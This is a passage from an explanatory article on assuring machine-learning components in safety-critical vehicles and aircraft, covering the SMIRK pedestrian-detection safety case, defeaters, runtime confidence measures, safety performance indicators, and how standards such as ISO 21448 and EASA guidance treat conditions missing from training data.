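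An alarm from SMIRK's monitor therefore prevents braking, whereas an alarm on the construction-site robot makes it stop. Borg and colleagues chose this design for SMIRK because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but can do almost nothing about needless sudden braking, which can also kill.

The safety case keeps the operational design domain (ODD) very small. It allows only single-lane country roads with clear markings, speeds up to 70 km/h, clear weather with the sun overhead, and clean sensors. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

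The simulator supplied eight pedestrian figures and five plain shapes, which stood for objects that should not trigger the brake. The team trained the network on three adults and a cylinder, then tested it internally on two other adults, a sphere and a cone. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the network ran the final verification with a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid. The final tests therefore included kinds of people missing from training. The table gives the results.

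| Measure | Limit used in the results | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first two rows are percentages of all images, including a few without a pedestrian, so even a perfect network would score below 100% in the first row. Without the monitor, the network made too many false detections, about half of them pyramids. The monitor rejected every shape, which brought the false detection rate within the limit.

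But the monitor also rejected people, and within 50 metres the number of images with a missed pedestrian rose from 165 to 2,927. In Borg and colleagues' breakdown by type of pedestrian, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were images of the construction worker. The monitor had been trained on images of three adults in casual or business clothes, and it treated him as an anomaly in about 4% of his images. SMIRK is also designed to keep rejecting any object it has rejected once, so a single wrong rejection could disable the brake for the rest of an encounter.

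This did not show up in the internal tests. Both adults in those images wore casual or business-casual clothes, and the monitor added only 20 misses.

The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of settings appeared at least once. The car braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started 15 or 20 metres away, too close for the car to stop. The car braked in time in all four scenarios that included the construction worker. It did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with plain shapes.

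Borg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not systematically analysed how the safety case would carry over to a real car. They expect the data and deployment stages to change most. Their simulated scenes hardly vary except for moving clouds, and only scripted objects appear. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether SMIRK would mistake a bush or a shadow for a person. Every pedestrian also has the same simulated radar signature. The monitor is so unreliable at close range that SMIRK ignores it within 10 metres.

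Another limit is that the monitor runs only after the network has found a pedestrian, so it gives no alarm when fog hides someone from the network. An early version that examined the whole image showed promise at detecting fog and nightfall but could not identify the plain shapes.

The 93% target is another weakness, because it comes from the example in AMLAS and not from a calculation of how many people the car would hit. Borg and colleagues confirmed that SMIRK could meet the target, but that doesn't show the target is safe enough.

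### A claim with its conditions attached

"SMIRK is safe" would be much too broad a conclusion from this evidence. A claim that developers can defend states a rate, an ODD and the assumptions on which the rate depends. For the construction-site robot, it might be that the robot, on this site and at no more than 1 metre per second, strikes a person in at most 1 in a million encounters while these assumptions hold:

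1. No more than 0.1% of encounters happen in dust.
2. The dust on the site affects the camera in the same way as the dust in the tests.
3. The software, the camera and its mounting are the ones that the engineers tested.
4. The range finder and the brakes work as well in dust and mud as the safety case states.
5. The robot stays on the site.
6. The robot meets no dangerous condition that is missing from the safety case.

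Developers can check the first five by measurement or inspection, but they can't check the sixth directly because they don't know what to look for. The sixth is also the easiest to leave out, even though the claim doesn't follow from the evidence without it.

Writing the assumptions down also shows how much they contribute to the risk:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm | all assumptions hold) + Σ P(assumption i fails)

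This is true even if the assumptions tend to fail together. Suppose each of the six fails in 10 of every million encounters. The upper limit is then 1 + 6 × 10 = 61 collisions per million encounters, even though the robot meets its target of 1 per million whenever the assumptions hold. More tests under the same assumptions could lower the limit only to 60.

### Recording the reasons for doubt

A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute built a method around defeaters in *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015). A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, as a video of the robot failing to detect a worker would. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for example because someone mislabelled the test images. An undercutting defeater is a reason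 the claim might not follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. For example, a detector may have passed 5,000 tests, but if all of them were in clear air, the results don't show that it works in other conditions.

The objection that the training data omit an important condition is an undercutting defeater, and it applies to every learned component that works outdoors. Developers can answer it in several ways.

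| Answer | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|
| We added the condition to the data and tested it | The data may omit other conditions |
| We excluded the condition from the ODD | The robot or its operator may not recognise it in time |
| New kinds of event are rare in our logs | The logs omit events that nobody noticed, and a rare event can still be deadly |
| A monitor detects unfamiliar images | Its developers tested it only on the kinds of novelty they chose |
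| The speed limit and the range finder prevent harm even if the detector fails | The same condition may affect the range finder or the brakes |
| We accept the remaining risk | Somebody has to justify accepting a risk that nobody can measure precisely |

The first two answers help only with conditions that somebody has named. The others can reduce the risk from unnamed conditions, and they work better in combination, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. For example, a cloud of wet cement might cause several of them to fail at once by resembling plain grey sky in the monitor's input, coating the range finder and making the ground slippery.

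Bloomfield and Rushby also use defeaters in Assurance 2.0, their approach to safety cases. Developers can refute a defeater, change the design or the argument to remove it, or leave it in place as a residual doubt and explain why the risk is tolerable. An omitted condition will usually leave some residual doubt, and the defeater should then stay visible to whoever decides whether the robot may operate.

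### Putting a number on confidence

Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, support the claimed rate with a calculation. They divide the possible inputs into cells small enough that everything in a cell should have the same label. They then estimate the probability of a wrong answer on a random input:

P(error) = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

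Opᵢ is the probability that an input in use falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong. Both are estimates, and their uncertainty carries over to the total error rate, so developers can state how confident they are that this rate is below a given limit.

The weak point for untrained conditions is Opᵢ, which developers estimate from a sample of operational data. If the sample contains no dust, the dusty cells get a probability close to zero and add almost nothing to the total, however badly the network performs in them. In the earlier dust example, the estimate would be the clear-air rate of 1 missed person in 10,000, although the actual overall rate was about 1 in 5,000. The stated uncertainty would not account for this error, because it reflects only the sampled data.

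Another approach is to recalculate confidence while the system runs. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) does this for a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera and a neural network. The assurance measure is the probability that the nose wheel is within 2 metres of the centre line. A statistical model calculates this probability from the camera image, the network's estimates of position and heading, the aircraft's recent movement, and an alarm for unusual images. The model also forecasts the probability for the next two seconds.

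If the probability of being 2 metres or more off the line reaches 30%, the system treats the claim as false, and the aircraft can slow down or stop. Asaadi and colleagues chose this threshold with their industrial partners to balance the risk of leaving the runway against the risk of stopping too often. The threshold is used to decide when to act during a taxi run and is not a tolerable accident rate.

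Tests of the assurance measure covered weather and times of day that neither the network nor the statistical model had been trained on. One network had been trained only in clear weather. Under an overcast sky, its own position estimates revealed 1% of the occasions when the aircraft was more than 2 metres off the line. The assurance measure revealed 99%, but it also raised false alarms on 20% of the occasions when the aircraft was within the limit. In clear weather at 11:45 a.m., which looks like the more familiar setting, the network's estimates revealed 20% of the violations and the assurance measure 80%, so the measure still missed one in five.

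This work extended an earlier method for the network alone. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023) describe that method in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, and first presented it at a conference in 2019. They fitted a Gaussian process to 600 images taken at noon, in clear or overcast weather. This statistical model predicts the network's error on each image and how uncertain that prediction is, based on the assumption that similar images lead to similar errors.

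On other images from those conditions, 91% of the network's errors fell within two standard deviations of the prediction, close to the 95% expected from a perfect model. In noon fog and in clear weather at 6 p.m., the predicted uncertainty rose noticeably, and Asaadi and colleagues concluded that neither the network nor the Gaussian process could be trusted there. The estimate also failed in familiar conditions. For about the first 350 images of one clear noon run, the uncertainty was large, but some of the network's errors still fell outside the predicted range. Asaadi and colleagues suspect that the 600 images did not represent that part of the run well enough.

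When an image is unlike all the examples given to a Gaussian process, the width of its uncertainty range depends mainly on its developers' initial assumptions. A wide range is a useful warning, but it doesn't measure how wrong the network is in fog. The warning may also fail to appear, because the Gaussian process, like some novelty detectors, relies on features the network extracts, and these may be the same in fog as in clear air.

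Other researchers assign a confidence to each claim in a safety case and combine these numbers into a single confidence for the top claim. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). They found that the methods could give implausible results, and that their proponents had rarely tested them beyond an illustrative example. A number for one measurable claim, such as the aircraft's position, is easier to defend than a number for a whole argument because someone can compare it with the truth.

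### Revising the safety case in operation

Assumptions that hold when developers write a safety case can fail later. In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which developers revise throughout a system's life. Asaadi and colleagues say that software can update a probability during a mission and act on it at once, but that the written argument should change between missions, because its purpose is to convince people, who need time to read it.

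Developers also need to know when to revise it. Philip Koopman recommends safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the safety case. When a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt. The robot's developers might use these:

| Claim | Indicator | Trigger for revision |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1% of encounters happen in dust | Monthly share of encounters in dust | More than 0.1% |
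| The detector misses at most 1 person in 1,000 | People whom the range finder detects and the detector misses | Four or more in 1,000 encounters |
| The brakes slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second | Daily braking check | Any lower reading |
| The robot stays on the site | Position log | One departure |
| The list of dangerous conditions is complete | Near misses that match nothing on the list | One |

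Setting the trigger at four misses allows for chance. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability of four or more misses in 1,000 encounters is about 2%, so the developers would seldom revise a correct claim by mistake. A single departure from the site is enough to trigger a revision, because the claim allows none.

An indicator needs a source of information other than the component it checks. The detector can't log a person it has missed, so the developers rely on the range finder. This tells them nothing about people both sensors miss, but they could find some of these people by reviewing a random sample of video.

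The same idea applies to Waymo's vehicles entering closed freeway lanes. If Waymo's safety case included a claim that the June 2026 update had solved the problem, the incursions that autumn contradicted it, even though nobody was hurt.

Software updates call for revision too. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment stage each time they update the component.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

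Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and may overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She recommends that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe.

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for decades. They treated the work largely as paperwork and missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

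Defenders of safety cases reply that every kind of assessment is open to this bias, and that a written argument at least gives critics something specific to attack. Defeaters are a partial remedy because they make looking for objections part of writing the case. But the people writing the case can still choose weak objections they know how to answer, so it helps if someone else writes the defeaters. There is little experimental evidence on how well any of this works.

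SMIRK's safety case had many of the recommended protections. The team held two formal inspections of its requirements and data plans, engineers outside the development team ran the final tests, and a journal's reviewers examined the paper. Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK met every requirement in verification. Yet the written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, while the results use a limit of 3%. With its monitor, SMIRK scored 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. One of the two limits may be a mistake in the text. The discussion of weak results also concentrates on children and partly hidden pedestrians, and does not mention that the monitor rejected the construction worker far more often than anyone else. Readers can find both problems only because the team published its requirements and detailed results, which companies seldom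 do for the vehicles they put on the road.

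## What do standards and regulators accept as enough?

SMIRK's developers took their 93% detection target from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Few standards or regulations set a failure rate for conditions missing from training that the maker of a real car or aircraft could use instead. Most specify what developers should examine and record, but let them choose the rate. Standards are mostly voluntary and agreed on by committees of engineers, while regulations are binding law. Regulators often accept compliance with a standard as evidence of safety.

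### A hazard without a malfunction

*A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* (Wäschle, Thaler and colleagues, 2022) explains that ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions. For random hardware faults, the standard sets numerical targets, the strictest being less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard prescribes design and testing methods for it instead of a failure rate.

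The construction-site robot could miss a worker in dust without malfunctioning, with every chip working and the network giving the output its weights determine. Uber's car in Tempe was not malfunctioning either when it delayed braking for one second, because its engineers had designed it to do that.

Wäschle and colleagues also report an analysis by Rick Salay and colleagues, who found that a learned component could satisfy much, but not all, of ISO 26262. Training data are always incomplete, and a neural network doesn't divide into smaller parts that engineers can specify separately. Some of the software techniques the standard requires also make sense only for code that programmers write step by step.

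ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses this gap. It covers hazards that arise even though everything works as built, for example because a sensor or an algorithm isn't good enough for the conditions. Developers sort scenarios by whether they have identified them and whether they are hazardous. For the robot, the four groups might look like this:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Thick dust, in which tests showed that the detector misses people | Light haze, in which tests showed that it works |
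| **Unknown** | A reflection that hides workers and that nobody has thought of | A new kind of vehicle that nobody listed but the detector handles correctly |

Developers address known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or narrowing the operational design domain (ODD), then testing the result. They search for unknown ones through expert analysis, varied simulations and long periods of driving. Nobody can count the undiscovered scenarios, so the standard requires evidence that the risk from them is acceptably low.

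Developers choose an acceptance criterion, such as a rate of harm no higher than that of human drivers, and turn it into a target for testing. Suppose the robot's developers accept one dangerous event in 10,000 hours. The 3 / r formula for road testing, under the same assumptions, would require 30,000 hours without such an event for 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than that.

A target like this is measurable and covers conditions missing from training without listing them. But ISO 21448 doesn't set the rate. Developers who chose one event in 1,000 hours would need only 3,000 hours of testing, and they would have to persuade somebody else that the looser limit was acceptable.

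### How complete do the data have to be?

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. Developers derive data requirements from the safety requirements, look for gaps, and argue that the trained component is safe enough. UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case with evidence and reasoning for every claim. Both require developers to justify gaps in the training data but let them decide how much coverage to claim.

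In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the corresponding process learning assurance, which covers how developers collect data, train a model and check the result. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) applies an early version of EASA's guidance to an aircraft taxiing along a runway in a flight simulator. A network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing, and a simple controller steers.

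NASA Ames researchers He and Schumann list 19 relevant EASA objectives. One requires developers to record the inputs and operating conditions that guided their choice of data. When He and Schumann plotted one set of training runs, they found that it covered ordinary trips down the runway but not an aircraft joining it halfway along. The objective gave no rule for judging whether that coverage was sufficient, and they left the decision to the designers.

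Developers can also follow much of the process without covering an obviously important condition. Pérez-Castán, Pérez Sanz and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Assurance Analysis for Further Certification Process of Machine Learning Techniques*, used EASA's process to develop a tool that predicts when two aircraft will pass too close to each other. They had 2.8 million samples from 15 days of flights in Swiss airspace but couldn't include the weather. They still concluded that their analysis covered most of the process.

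The tool was a concept, so the team skipped the early stages in which developers define requirements. If the team had been applying for approval, it might have noticed the missing weather at those stages. Later checks couldn't reveal the gap because the test samples came from the same 15 days as the training samples. Pérez-Castán and colleagues also report a 99.9% success rate, although the tool missed 16% of the situations it was supposed to flag. A requirement for a high score therefore needs to specify which score.

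Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA does not specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives, and describes how to meet them as an open question. EASA has supported MLEAP, a research project on ways to assess whether data are complete and representative. EASA (2026) describes these topics as central to making AI assurance practicable.

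### A margin on the error rate

EASA's guidance does include some arithmetic. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA suggests estimating a model's error rate in operation from its error rate on the development data and the generalisation gap, which is the difference to expect on new data:

E_out ≤ E_in + gap

If a network fails on 2% of the development images and the gap is at most 1.7 percentage points, the safety assessment should allow for failures on 3.7% of images. If the aircraft can tolerate only 3%, the developers have to constrain the training further or change the rest of the system.

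EASA acknowledges that these error rates are averages. If snow makes up 0.1% of the inputs, failing on every snowy image adds only 0.1 percentage points to a network's error rate, so the network could meet the 3.7% limit and still be useless in snow. EASA therefore also tells developers to look for parts of the ODD where errors are unusually common, but developers can find those parts only where they have data.

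The concept paper also requires developers to assess how aleatory uncertainty, which is randomness in the data such as sensor noise, affects the whole system. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, for example when the training data don't adequately cover the ODD. EASA addresses this through the learning assurance objectives instead, so for untrained conditions the agency relies mainly on the quality of the development process.

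EASA is much firmer about which uses it will accept. Aviation engineers assign each component an assurance level based on how serious its failure could be. EASA says it will initially reject applications in which a learned component includes parts at level A or B, the two highest levels for aircraft, which normally correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failures. Similar limits apply to air traffic systems. EASA cites its limited operating experience and the lack of accepted methods for the most critical uses, and plans to revisit the restriction.

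### Outside the permitted conditions

EASA expects developers to plan for inputs outside the ODD. This may require a monitor that recognises such inputs, functions that take over from the model, and procedures for alerting people. EASA notes that checking whether inputs are within the ODD can be simple when they are a few numbers, but is much harder for images.

The National Academies' 2025 report explains that a system that may operate only in clear weather needs a way to detect fog, and that a learned component used for this will also make mistakes. Collecting test data for a novelty detector is also paradoxical, because once developers have examples of a novel condition, they will usually want to train on them. If they hold some back for testing, they must assume that those examples represent future novelties, which may not be true. The report concludes that developers cannot check assumptions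 of this kind before deployment (Finding 3-7).

Limits are easier to enforce for conditions that developers can name. In simulation, He and Schumann tested a runway network that had learned only from images taken at 9 a.m. They used a statistical program to choose informative runs, and counted a run as successful if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet of the centre line. The system performed satisfactorily in the morning and better around noon, but its success rate fell after 2 p.m. By mid-afternoon, the aircraft's shadow on the runway interfered with the network, and the system effectively stopped working.

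He and Schumann's monitor therefore allows the system to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. This rule is easy to check, but it uses the time of day as a substitute for the shadow's position, which also depends on the season and the runway's direction. Performance began to fall at 2 p.m., so allowing operation until 2:30 p.m. is reasonable only if the decline is gradual.

The study found another weakness by adding dirt to the simulated camera lens. One network worked better overall but failed when the dirt was in certain places, while the other was less sensitive to dirt. The monitor can switch networks when it detects dirt in those places. If neither network is suitable, it can switch to a fallback that engineers have assured separately. This arrangement resembles the Simplex architecture and follows ASTM F3269, a standard for drones. All these results come from a simulator and cover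 only the conditions He and Schumann chose to vary.

Monitoring also continues after approval. EASA's concept paper requires measurements, with thresholds that the developers again choose, to show whether design assumptions still hold. These measurements are much like Koopman's safety performance indicators.

### Drawing the ODD around the data

Developers could avoid some untrained conditions by permitting operation only where they have data. To set those limits, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) propose calculating the ODD from recorded operating conditions, such as altitude and speed, in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. Engineers usually write the ODD from expert knowledge before collecting data.

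Each recorded point xᵢ supports the conditions near it. With a single variable, its support for a new condition x is

αᵢ(x) = e^(−(x − xᵢ)² / (2s²))

where s sets how far the support extends. The method combines the support from all the points:

α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

A condition x belongs to the ODD if α(x) reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose the construction-site robot has worked at 10°C and 12°C, s is 1 degree, and the threshold is 0.5. At 11°C, each of the two recorded temperatures gives a support of 0.61. The combined support α(x) is about 0.85, so the robot may operate. At 15°C, α(x) is about 0.01, so it may not.

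The method calculates s from the distances between recorded points. It uses held-out records to set the threshold so that at most a chosen share of ordinary conditions is excluded. Developers can also supply examples of forbidden conditions, and the method reduces the support around them.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on data for two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical manoeuvres and one for horizontal. More than 99% of the test conditions it accepted belonged to the known ODD. But it accepted only 59% of the conditions inside the known vertical ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal one, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of either.

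In another test, the team removed a region from the vertical data. The smallest convex shape around the remaining points wrongly included 54.7% of the test points from the missing region. The new method wrongly included 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% when it was given examples from that region. The 4.2% figure is more relevant to unknown conditions because developers have no examples of them.

This is a strict way to keep the ODD inside the training data, but it works only for recorded variables. If the robot's log contains temperature and speed but not dust, a dusty day at 11°C is inside the calculated ODD. Christensen and colleagues also warn that their method shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe, and they describe the result as one item of evidence for a safety case. The calculated ODD includes any dangerous conditions in the records and leaves out safe conditions that were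 never recorded.

### From guidance to law

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules, publishing its first proposal on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period for the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, EASA had yet to respond to the comments or publish the second proposal.

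EASA also released a draft of a new concept paper in June 2026. EASA (2026) says the draft extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Like the earlier concept papers, it is guidance and does not create legal duties by itself.

The AI Act will not fill the gap directly. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Act's duties for AI safety components in regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028. For cars and aircraft, the Act relies mainly on each sector's own legislation to include its requirements.

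The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been developing ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard for AI in aviation with "process standard" in its working title. They also publish the joint standard that EASA cites for assigning assurance levels to aircraft components.

On the roads, United Nations Regulation No. 157 has covered automated lane-keeping systems since 2021. It prohibits the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and for some manoeuvres it gives a formula. When a slower car cuts in, for example, the original text requires the system to avoid a collision if the time to impact is more than

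v / 12 + 0.35 seconds

where v is the closing speed in metres per second, and provided that the other car's sideways movement was visible for long enough. At a closing speed of 12 metres per second, the limit is 1.35 seconds, or about 16 metres. The formula allows 0.35 seconds before braking at 6 metres per second every second. It sets a clear limit for a manoeuvre that the regulation's drafters anticipated, whether or not the training data contained it. A condition that nobody could reasonably foresee falls outside the general requirement.

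UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation on automated driving, which relies on a safety case, tests, monitoring in service and an audit of the manufacturer. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for automated vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it doesn't set a crash rate.

US federal law lets manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator can seek a recall if it finds a dangerous defect. This process usually addresses a difficult condition only after vehicles have encountered it, as in the Waymo recalls.

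### A number or a documented process?

| Document | Requirement that bears on untrained conditions | Who sets a measurable limit? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Control of hazards from malfunctions | The standard, but only for random hardware faults |
| ISO 21448 | Evidence that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptably low | The developer |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Data requirements, a search for gaps and a safety argument | The developer |
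| UL 4600 | A safety case with evidence for each claim | The developer |
| EASA's 2024 concept paper | Learning assurance, monitoring and a response to inputs outside the ODD | The developer, although EASA at first excludes the most critical uses |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | No reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions | The regulation, for some named manoeuvres |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Principles that aim for the safety of careful and competent drivers | Nobody in the Act itself |

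ISO 21448 comes closest to a measurable criterion for conditions that nobody has identified, because a limit on the total rate of dangerous events also covers events in those conditions. The limits in UN Regulation No. 157 are more precise but apply only to specified manoeuvres. Otherwise, a developer can comply by documenting a careful process and defending the result.

A good argument for relying on process is that testing cannot show that catastrophic failures occur no more than once in a billion hours. Aviation has faced this problem with conventional software for decades. Its standard for flight software, DO-178C, requires more rigorous development and checking for more critical software, but does not require a measured failure rate.

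However, that method depends on written requirements. Engineers can trace each part of a conventional program to a requirement and check that the program does what it should. But EASA notes that requirements may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour. Developers could follow every step carefully and still have no requirement, data or test for snow on the runway.

The National Academies conclude in Finding 3-8 that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical assumptions discount rare events. They call for components that keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating conditions. They propose that developers divide those conditions into scenarios and set an accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where errors would do more harm. If snow is one of the listed scenarios, a network that fails on every snowy image can't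 pass on its average score. The National Academies also suggest having several teams write the requirements independently. If only one of three teams lists snow, the list of scenarios is probably missing other conditions too.
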